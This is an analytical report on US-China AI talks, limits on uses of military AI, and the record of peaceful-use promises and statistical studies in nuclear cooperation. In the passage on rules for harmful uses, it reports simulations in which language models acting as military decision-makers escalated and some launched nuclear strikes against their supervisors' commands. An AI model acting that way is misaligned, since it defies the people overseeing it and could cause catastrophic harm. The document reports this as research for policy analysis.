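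The 2026 talks between the United States and China have not produced limits on use. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The announcements from both governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but name no use that either country must give up. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Keeping human judgment in command could become a rule on use, but sharing methods does not oblige either side to adopt one.

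Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to agree, at most, to notify each other of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other.

Even so, a channel could make a later ban on some uses easier to keep. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain held back from bombing each other's cities, until German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated against Berlin. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules are harder to maintain when states can break them by accident. AI agents raise the same problem because they may break into a foreign network without orders. A quick warning over the channel might persuade the victim that the break-in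 was an accident.

### The missing precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues make a historical objection to treaties that would restrain the leading powers. They find no clear case of great powers accepting verifiable limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Small states have accepted such limits, but they could rely on a great power for protection, while a great power would have to rely on an uncertain coalition of weaker states.

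The Biological Weapons Convention is an apparent counterexample because great powers signed it and it covers development, but its members agreed to no verification and had nuclear weapons as a substitute. British analysts of the time thought germ weapons would add almost no deterrence beyond the hydrogen bomb. Their assessment is useful evidence of the weapons' low value because it doesn't rely on the fact that states gave them up. The Soviet Union evidently saw more value in germ weapons, since it flagrantly violated the unverified ban.

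The ABM Treaty is a harder case for Emery-Xu and colleagues. They describe it as a limit on deployment, but it also banned the development of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each superpower checked the other's compliance with its own intelligence, which was much better at detecting tests than laboratory work. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that missile defence would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. The withdrawal supports their argument, but if critics can discount any weapon that states agreed to limit, no treaty will count as a precedent. They therefore need independent evidence of each weapon's value.

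Great powers have accepted close inspection of weapons they could do without. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable physical measurement can show whether an AI system will do harm.

The claim that there is no precedent is mainly about limiting development, and great powers have a better record of limiting use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no other weapon could replace it and no inspectors enforced restraint. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but Lamberth and Scharre think norms also played a role, particularly in restraint towards countries that could not retaliate in kind. They warn that the taboo against nuclear use may be weakening.

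The historical record favours modest rules for AI. Governments may well agree not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, because few leaders want to hand over that decision. They are less likely to give up AI that finds targets or breaks into networks if they expect it to win wars.

### Restraint without inspection

States can keep a rule without inspectors if each can see violations and retaliate. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They conclude that the prospect of retaliation in kind matters much more to a treaty's success than its legal status does. On that basis, an unverified ban on AI attacks against hospitals could work between two countries if each would notice such attacks and could retaliate.

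Rules that bind every holder would work much less well for covert uses. States value cyber weapons largely because they are secret, and a rival that learns what is in an arsenal can prepare for it. States therefore resist inspection, and a victim may not know whom to punish. Retaliation in kind does little to deter terrorists, who have no hospitals of their own to protect. Governments can prosecute terrorists or build defences against them, and in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts discuss whether their countries could cooperate to counter them.

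Rules on harmful uses also do little about harm that nobody intended. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that such rules address deliberate misuse but not a malfunction or loss of control in a permitted use. A treaty could keep AI out of certain critical systems, but the risk of failure would remain wherever AI was still used. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models played military decision-makers. In one set, all five models showed escalation, and in another, some models launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisors' commands. Simulations are weak evidence of what a deployed system would do, but a commander using such a system could cause the same kind of failure without breaking any rule on use.

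A dangerous system might also do harm during development, before anyone uses it in a way that a treaty could forbid. Toner excludes the risk of losing control of AI from her case for adaptation. She argues that people have long experience of criminals with better tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. She is also pessimistic about misuse if several new threats arrive within a few years, because defenders would have too little time to adapt to any of them.

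## Whether promises of peaceful nuclear use were kept

Anyone deciding whether to share a technology on conditions has to guess whether the recipient will honor them. Nuclear suppliers have obtained promises of peaceful use since the 1950s. Many of the agreements are public, and governments have declassified much of the related correspondence, so one can compare what some buyers promised with what they did.

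### India and the meaning of "peaceful"

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. The reactor burned natural uranium and needed heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) to keep the chain reaction going. The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water. Reactors of this type are very well suited to making plutonium for bombs.

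In Article III of the Canadian agreement, India agreed to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The American contract put a similar limit on the heavy water. Neither document provided for inspections, and the IAEA did not exist yet. India later made its own fuel for the reactor, so it avoided the conditions a foreign supplier might have attached.

The CIRUS reactor started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s Indian engineers were separating its plutonium at a plant they had built nearby. On 18 May 1974 they used some of that plutonium to explode a device under the Rajasthan desert. The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken any promise.

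The claim was more plausible in 1974 than it sounds now. American scientists had spent more than a decade studying how to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosions, and Soviet engineers were still using them for such purposes. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises members a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. The treaty's ban still covers peaceful devices, because a device built to dig a harbour could also be used as a weapon. But India had not signed the treaty, and its promises of 1956 contained no such ban.

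Before India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and Canada had both tried to settle what its promise of peaceful use meant. In November 1970 the United States told India in writing that using American heavy water to make plutonium for a peaceful explosive would violate their contract. In October 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi that such a use of Canadian equipment would make Canada reassess its nuclear cooperation with India. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements in light of a "hypothetical contingency". India therefore knew how its suppliers understood the promise and had avoided agreeing with them. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists behind the test, said that the device had been a bomb.

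Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976. India finished a half-built Canadian power reactor by itself, several years late. The United States reacted more mildly. American officials at first said their heavy water had played no part in the test, but conceded in 1976 that it probably had. Neither supplier could take back the CIRUS reactor, which India ran until 2010 and then closed under a later nuclear deal with the United States.

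### Norway's heavy water in Israel

In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water, which Israel promised in writing to use only for peaceful purposes. The terms of this agreement were better because they allowed Norway to verify how the water was used.

A Norwegian inspector looked at the heavy water in 1961, while it was still in storage. Israel later put it into the reactor that French companies were building at Dimona, and Norway did not ask to see it again for a quarter of a century. It asked in 1987, after the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu had told a British newspaper that Dimona was producing plutonium for bombs. Israel refused. After three years of negotiation, it agreed to sell about half of the heavy water back. (Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though few outsiders doubt it.)

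Regular inspections by Norway might not have caught Israel, because Norway had the right to check only the heavy water it had supplied. Inspectors would have found that heavy water in the reactor, which is consistent with peaceful research. The forbidden step was separating plutonium, which according to Vanunu took place in an underground plant elsewhere on the site. American scientists visited Dimona in most years between 1961 and 1969 and never saw that plant.

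Both suppliers might still have learned enough to raise concerns while the reactor was new, but Norway gave up that chance by failing to ask. A right of inspection is of little use if the supplier does not want to know what an inspection would find. Norway was a small country that had already been paid, so it had few reasons to start a dispute.

### Taiwan and South Korea under pressure

The United States had much more to withhold from Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on it for defence as well as reactors and fuel.

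In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor much like CIRUS, this time with IAEA inspections. Taiwanese scientists also began building facilities to separate plutonium. In September 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan's government promised Washington it would do no work related to reprocessing. The Americans were now asking for an activity limit. In 1977 they sent experts to look at the laboratories and insisted that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing equipment.

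Taiwan secretly resumed its nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. The United States learned of it partly from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been reporting to the CIA and left for America in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor permanently and send its used fuel to the United States. Taiwan's 1976 promise had not prevented the programme from resuming, even with American backing for the promise and inspectors on the site. Stopping the programme took an informant and a second round of pressure, which deprived Taiwan of the reactor.

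South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began seeking the option of building a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. His government negotiated with a French company for a reprocessing plant and with Canada for another CIRUS-type reactor. After the Indian test, American officials could see that the reactor and the plant together could produce plutonium for a bomb. They warned Seoul that it was risking an American loan for its next power reactor and possibly the wider alliance. Canada would sell South Korea a power reactor only if it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in April 1975. Seoul gave up the research reactor and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

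South Korean scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium in an undeclared experiment in 1982, and in 2000 others enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium. Their government disclosed both in 2004. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, but inspectors had missed the first experiment for 22 years.

These two cases are the best evidence for the view that a supplier can enforce a promise after the transfer. In both, Washington could name a plant or a laboratory that it wanted closed, without having to prove what anyone intended to do with the plutonium. It intervened before either country had separated enough plutonium for a bomb, and it could threaten to withhold protection that neither could get elsewhere. India did not depend on American protection in this way in 1974. A company selling reactors would not have had this leverage either, so the two cases are evidence about alliances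 at least as much as about conditions of sale.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the mid-1970s it bought the Osirak research reactor from France, along with fuel enriched to 93 per cent. Iraq promised peaceful use in both the treaty and the sale agreement, and IAEA inspectors were to check the fuel. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, before it had started up. Saddam Hussein's government then expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. Inspectors visited only declared sites, where they found nothing wrong.

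Most of that programme relied on Iraq's own engineering and on equipment bought under false pretences, so it offers little evidence about whether promises attached to reactors were kept. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to divert enriched uranium from its inspected French and Soviet reactor fuel to make one bomb. The 1991 war stopped this effort, and the UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to surrender its bomb-usable material and let inspectors destroy the equipment. France and the Soviet Union could not have achieved the same result by stopping deliveries, since Iraq already had the fuel.

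North Korea got a research reactor from the Soviet Union in the 1960s, but made its plutonium in a larger one that it built itself, using published information about a British design. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 at the urging of Moscow, which had offered it power reactors, and then delayed accepting full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon concluded from samples that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

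Under a different bargain with the United States in 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection, in return for heavy fuel oil and two power reactors that would be harder to use for a bomb. This activity limit held for eight years at the plants it covered. North Korea had also promised, in a 1992 declaration with South Korea, to have no enrichment plants, but it was secretly acquiring the means to build one. After American officials confronted it in 2002, the oil deliveries stopped and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It again announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. An activity limit had failed too, because nobody was inspecting for enrichment.

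Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the fact that no state has developed nuclear weapons while a member. The claim is correct if "developed" means finished. Iraq tried to build a weapon while a member but ran out of time. North Korea ran its reactor, separated plutonium and learned to enrich uranium as a member, then left the treaty before its first test. By the 1990s, while North Korea was still a member, American intelligence thought it might already have enough plutonium for a bomb or two.

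### Iran up to late 2026

Iran's main suppliers of enrichment technology did not ask it to promise peaceful use. Its first centrifuges came from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. The network also supplied North Korea and Libya, as Nephew and Bowen note. Iran had made its promise to the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its inspection agreement, and in 2006 the board reported Iran to the Security Council.

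In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear activities, including a cap of 3.67 per cent on enrichment. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying until the United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stock contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as a rough measure of what a country needs for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if enriched further.

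Iran's uranium stockpile probably survived the June strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but nobody outside Iran can now say where it is. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. They have never seen the plant and do not know its exact location or condition, according to a confidential IAEA report cited in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026). Diplomats suspect that the plant is in tunnels near a place where Iran stores uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

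The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, though it did not find that Iran had diverted any. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in October that he saw no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) recounts. Without access, inspectors cannot establish whether a country has diverted material. The IAEA's board still referred Iran to the Security Council in September for failing to meet its inspection obligations.

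Iran denies wanting a bomb and blames its attackers for the present situation. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) argued that the agency's report traced the situation to the American and Israeli strikes. The agency has since acknowledged that the attacks were unprecedented. The strikes explain a delay better than they explain 17 months without access for inspectors. In mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to lead to talks on a final settlement. Xinhua's *Iran's MPs urge decisive stance on U.S. "ending" peace MoU* (2026) reports that within weeks the two were fighting again and President Trump had declared the ceasefire over. In November Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. At a board meeting that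 week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

In September 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, the only facility open to them. The part of the programme that outsiders can still see is therefore the one subject to a supplier's conditions, in this case Russia's. But it is also the part least useful for a bomb, so Iran gives up little by opening it.

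The Kremlin still does not want Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, although Iran's parliament has withdrawal bills ready. Withdrawal would not move the uranium. Bombing destroyed buildings and may have delayed a weapon considerably, but it also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium.

### The promises that nobody had to investigate

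These cases can't show how often governments keep such promises, because historians write about the ones where something went wrong or a supplier had to intervene. The United States alone had dozens of cooperation agreements by 1957, and a country that used its small research reactor to train physicists and make medical isotopes produced few alarming diplomatic cables. A list of famous cases therefore exaggerates how often buyers cheated, though it may also leave out cheating that nobody discovered. South Korea's cheating went undiscovered for two decades.

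Critics of Atoms for Peace sometimes overcount the countries that broke promises of peaceful use. An essay in Persuasion names France, Russia, Britain and India as countries that made bombs with "peaceful" dual-use power plants. But Britain and the Soviet Union had tested bombs before Eisenhower's speech, and France had decided for itself to build one. None of the three broke a promise to a supplier by doing so. The essay also lists South Africa, Iraq, Sweden, Italy, Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil and Argentina as countries that tried to do the same. Such a list can show that civil and military programmes overlapped, but not whether a buyer honoured its agreement.

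A kept promise does not prove that the promise mattered, because a government with no interest in a bomb will keep its word without any supervision. India might have built a plutonium reactor without Canada, though more slowly, and Israel might have found heavy water elsewhere. Estimating how much difference civil nuclear help made requires comparing many countries that received it with similar countries that did not. Individual cases are more useful for showing how an agreement failed, and suppliers used them that way when they rewrote their terms.

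### From aims to acts after 1974

The Indian test persuaded the main suppliers that they should stop offering easy terms to compete with one another. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978.

The guidelines addressed India's argument by requiring buyers to rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device, whatever the buyer called it. Suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. A buyer that got an enrichment plant had to promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent, in that plant or any copy of it, without the supplier's consent.

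The United States went further in its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. Non-nuclear-weapon states that wanted American reactors or fuel would have to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, including those that had nothing to do with the United States. They would need American permission to reprocess fuel that had come from America or been used in an American reactor. Washington could also demand its material and equipment back if the buyer exploded a device or ended its inspection agreement. (Taking back a reactor that has been running for ten years would be another matter.)

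The law conflicted with an earlier American promise. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had undertaken to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to Tarapur, a power plant that General Electric built near Bombay. India had accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused them at its other sites, so the new law required the United States to stop supplying the fuel. India replied that Congress could not rewrite an international agreement, and suggested that if the deliveries stopped, it would be free to reprocess the fuel it had already received.

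President Carter approved two last shipments of fuel to Tarapur in 1980, over the objections of the US nuclear regulator, and the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead and India would keep the inspections, which was the one practical gain. China and Russia each supplied Tarapur later. The cut-off therefore caused India some anxiety but little loss of electricity, and it affected a plant where India allowed inspections, while CIRUS continued to operate without them.

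Suppliers in the group did not all require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities until 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, those discoveries and the ones in North Korea also led the IAEA to draw up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the suppliers exempted India, whose nuclear test had led them to form the group, from the 1992 rule. India could then buy reactors and fuel again while keeping its nuclear weapons.

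Limiting what buyers could do, rather than their purpose in doing it, removed the argument about what "peaceful" means, but a determined buyer could still find another route. France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant and backed out under American pressure two years later. By then A. Q. Khan had brought home centrifuge designs from his job with a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan enriched uranium instead. Withholding the reprocessing plant blocked the plutonium route for years, but Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and Khan sold the centrifuge designs to others.

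In 2004, after the network's exposure, President George W. Bush asked suppliers to sell no enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it, and to make the Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear trade. Nephew and Bowen explain why this failed. Many countries that had the technology wanted some restriction but disagreed about its scope. Some other countries would accept no new limits until Israel joined the treaty, while others complained that the United States and its partners were already denying them the access the treaty had promised. In 2011 the suppliers settled for a list of criteria that buyers of such technology should meet. They also agreed that enrichment plants should be sold in a form the buyer could not copy, known as a black box.

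An honest buyer gives up more under an activity limit than under a purpose limit. A government that renounces enrichment has to keep buying foreign fuel, and it may wonder why Japan or Brazil can enrich when it cannot. A supplier therefore needs to offer more in return, and the American nuclear industry has had less to offer than it did in the 1950s. Nephew and Bowen point to two reactors in Georgia that cost more than twice their original budget, and to two in South Carolina that their owners abandoned after spending $9 billion. Russian and Chinese state companies can also offer a customer a reactor together with a generous loan.

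### The Emirates' pledge and the Saudi agreement

Only two partners have accepted the full American terms. The United Arab Emirates did so in 2009, and Nephew and Bowen say it largely wanted to show that a country could run a large modern nuclear industry without enrichment or reprocessing. Taiwan later accepted them too, probably because it needed American support against China. The Emirates has since built four South Korean power reactors and kept its pledge. This is the clearest success for an activity limit, though the Emirates wanted to make the promise and had little reason to break it.

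The pledge is also conditional. The Emirates negotiated the right to terms no worse than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, and the Saudi terms are looser.

| | Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after a two-year joint study, up to 5 per cent at first and perhaps 20 per cent after another study |
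| Reprocessing | Renounced | Not prohibited |
| Access for inspectors beyond the standard IAEA agreement | Additional Protocol, which can reach sites anywhere in the country | A separate agreement with the United States, limited to "covered sites" |
| Enrichment know-how | None needed | Kept from the Saudis |

The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that these terms will make a Saudi bomb more likely and set a dangerous precedent. In particular, the separate inspection agreement seems to cover only sites where Americans and Saudis work together, so it would not cover an undeclared plant elsewhere. Two side letters on how the governments will carry out the agreement are still classified.

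War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) compares the text with earlier leaks and is more favourable to the deal. The joint study has to consider the risk of proliferation as well as the economics. It also covers conversion, which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, so Saudi Arabia should not be able to build up a large supply of that gas for a secret plant. American law would forbid telling the Saudis how the enrichment process works. The Saudis have promised to do sensitive nuclear work only at covered sites and only with the United States. If they keep that promise, it matters less that inspectors have no special access to other sites.

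That defence works only while the Saudis comply, as War on the Rocks acknowledges. An inspection system also has to work when a government stops complying, and such a government would be unlikely to list a secret plant among the covered sites. The IAEA would still have its ordinary right to demand a special inspection, but when it did so in North Korea in 1993, the government announced its withdrawal from the treaty in response.

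The agreement would protect the know-how better than the material. US companies would build and run any enrichment plant without sharing the technology, according to Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*. If the Saudi government seized the plant, it would not know how to repair or copy the machines, but it would have the enriched uranium. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The 5 per cent cap therefore lengthens breakout time compared with a 20 per cent cap, but much less than having no enrichment plant would.

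Saudi Arabia has been unusually frank that its promise of peaceful nuclear use has an exception. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that the kingdom would get a bomb if Iran did, and nobody can currently verify whether Iran has one. Ynet relays a Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies think Riyadh has not ruled out getting a bomb. American officials defend their nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia by pointing out that the Saudis could turn to China or Russia instead, but the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) objects that Washington asked for almost nothing in return.

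President Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement he sent to Congress in August contains no such condition. The Arab Gulf States Institute thinks the Democratic majorities elected in November could obstruct the agreement even after it takes effect. The agreement runs for 30 years, and American reactors and related services would give Washington some influence throughout. But the most important decision, whether to allow enrichment on Saudi soil, would come soon after the first two years.

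## Whether civil nuclear help led to more weapons programmes

Since 2009, several political scientists have tried to estimate how much civil nuclear help contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons by comparing countries that received it with countries that did not. They disagree, partly because they counted different kinds of help and examined different outcomes.

A government can start a weapons programme, acquire a weapon, or become able to build one. Researchers commonly date the start of a programme from a cabinet-level decision to seek a bomb, or from work on equipment that has no other use. A country can start a programme without coming close to having a bomb, as Egypt did. Researchers date acquisition from a country's first test or, if it does not test, from when it first assembles a weapon it could deliver. They call a country latent if it could build a bomb fairly quickly but has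 not done so. Latent countries usually have an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Japan has long been able to build a bomb but has never started a programme.

Civil nuclear help almost certainly makes a country more able to build a bomb. It is harder to tell whether it leads more governments to start weapons programmes or to finish them.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country without foreign help has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and that help doubles this to 0.4 per cent. Over 20 years, the chance of starting one is about 3.9 per cent without help (1 − 0.998²⁰) and about 7.7 per cent with it (1 − 0.996²⁰).

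Of 100 countries that received civil nuclear help, about eight would start a weapons programme, nearly four more than without the help. A critic of nuclear exports could correctly say that help had doubled the risk, and an exporter that 92 of the 100 would start no programme. They would agree on these figures but disagree about how much harm four more weapons programmes would do.

Researchers would also have trouble establishing the numbers. If civil nuclear help doubled the risk of a weapons programme, researchers who followed 40 recipients and 40 other countries for 20 years should expect about three new programmes among the recipients and one or two among the others. But in nearly a third of such comparisons, the recipients would by chance have no more new programmes than the others.

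### What the researchers counted

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) measured help broadly, by the civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries had signed. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) counted only "sensitive" help, meaning help with the steps closest to making a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) looked at power reactors, including those that countries had built themselves.

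| Study | What it counted | Period | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civil cooperation agreements | 1950–2000 | Starting a programme; acquiring a weapon | Both more likely with help, especially for countries facing a security threat |
| Kroenig | Help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design, or a supply of bomb material | 1945–2000 | Acquiring a weapon | Yearly risk about eight times as high |
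| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | 1954–2000 for starts, 1954–2017 for acquisitions | Starting a programme; acquiring a weapon after starting one | No clear effect on either |

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied another form of nuclear help, the technical aid that the IAEA gives its members. According to Miller's summary of their 2014 article, countries that received aid related to making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA, which also inspects for diversion to weapons, may therefore have slightly increased the risk of it, although a country that asks for this kind of aid may already be considering nuclear weapons.

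### Civil agreements

Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, explains why ordinary civil nuclear help might be dangerous. It trains scientists and builds a nuclear bureaucracy, which makes a government more willing to start a weapons programme. The same people and equipment then make the programme more likely to succeed. Fuhrmann found this pattern even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

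The 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* separated the agreements by type and found that countries with agreements on nuclear power were also more likely to seek weapons. Miller objects that more than 20 of the countries with such agreements, including Ireland and Luxembourg, never began building a power reactor. An agreement may lead to years of training and equipment or to nothing, so the number of agreements is a rough measure of the help a country received.

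Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated the article with Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig had already found a reason to doubt the article's conclusion in his data. Countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons in every version of his model, though the difference was statistically significant only in some. He suggested that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working.

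### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Kroenig estimated that sensitive help, by contrast, multiplied a country's yearly risk of acquiring a weapon by about eight, after allowing for income, industrial capacity, rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, democracy and trade. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, the estimate was a little over four. When he compared recipients only with the most similar non-recipients, it rose to about thirteen.

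These estimates are very imprecise. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 28 for the factor of eight, and from under 2 to almost 100 for the factor of thirteen. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The result remained statistically significant when he removed any one of the three from the data, but not when he removed any two.

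His list of recipients also depends on judgement. It includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing, although he also cites Egypt in the same article as a country that failed for lack of substantial help. He counts 12 recipients, nine of which had no bomb by 2000, though one of those nine, North Korea, has since tested one.

A more serious difficulty in applying the result to conditional sales is that the suppliers were willing to help with weapons. France helped Israel with a weapon design and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. The Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen its ability to deter an American attack, and China later gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a bomb design. A supplier that provides a bomb design is not relying on a promise of peaceful use. Kroenig's result is therefore good evidence that a state can help another get the bomb if it wants to, but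 we can learn little from it about suppliers that try to prevent this.

### Power reactors

Miller examined 6,198 country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. Governments started weapons programmes in 0.51 per cent of country-years with a power reactor running or under construction, and in 0.20 per cent of those without. But the higher rate represents just four new programmes. Excluding reactors under construction reverses the comparison, to 0.17 per cent with a running reactor and 0.25 per cent without. The 0.17 per cent is a single programme, Argentina's, and historians dispute whether Argentina ever intended to build a bomb.

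Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which could make them more likely to seek a bomb anyway. After Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40 per cent higher in countries with a reactor running or under construction, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Having a substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller ran nine models with different measures of nuclear energy and different controls. In seven of them, the estimated effect of an energy programme was to reduce the risk, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

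Miller deliberately did not control for cooperation agreements, sensitive help or membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in these models. An energy programme might lead to a bomb by bringing in foreign technology, so controlling for that technology would hide part of the effect he was looking for. When he added some of these controls as a check, his results did not change much.

He concedes that his tests had limited power to detect an effect, because weapons programmes and energy programmes are both rare. He says this would worry him more if his estimates had been large and positive, but most were small and negative. That is a fair answer to people who expect a strong effect. However, his conclusion that the effect is "near-zero" is too strong, because his tests could easily have missed a doubling of the risk.

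There is even less evidence on whether nuclear energy helps a country finish a bomb. Seventeen weapons programmes have been active since 1954. Four of the nine in countries with nuclear energy succeeded, as did three of the eight in countries without it. These figures count North Korea as a country without nuclear energy, but foreign contractors briefly began building power reactors there in the early 2000s. Moving it to the other group makes the success rates five out of ten and two out of seven. With other researchers' lists of weapons programmes, the gap is smaller or the countries without nuclear energy succeeded more often.

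### Who gets help

Fuhrmann found that suppliers were more likely to give civil nuclear help to allies, countries that shared their enemies, and states already seeking nuclear weapons. They were less likely to help states that had legally renounced such weapons. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, also from 2009, Fuhrmann found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided suppliers' choices. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, likewise traced sensitive nuclear help mainly to the supplier's strategic position.

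A country with a dangerous neighbour attracts nuclear suppliers who fear the same neighbour, and it also has its own reason to want a bomb. Civil nuclear help and weapons programmes would then occur together even if the help had no effect. Studies that control for rivalries reduce this problem but do not remove it, because two countries with rivals may differ greatly in how threatened they feel.

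Checking whether the energy programme or the weapons programme came first also doesn't settle the matter. Miller measured energy programmes a year before the outcome, to avoid counting reactors that were built because a weapons programme already existed. But a government may want a bomb long before it decides to build one. Sweden, for example, planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for nuclear weapons.

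Energy programmes would also look safer than they are if suppliers had refused reactors to the countries most likely to seek a bomb, but Miller found few examples of this. The United States, for instance, tried to keep power reactors out of Libya and Iran but succeeded only in Libya.

### Help that gives the supplier a hold

Although nuclear energy makes a bomb technically easier to build, Miller argues that it also makes a weapons programme politically harder to get away with. A country that buys reactors usually has to admit inspectors, and its dealings with foreign companies give intelligence agencies more to watch. He compared 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of the assessments of countries with nuclear energy and in 52 per cent of the others.

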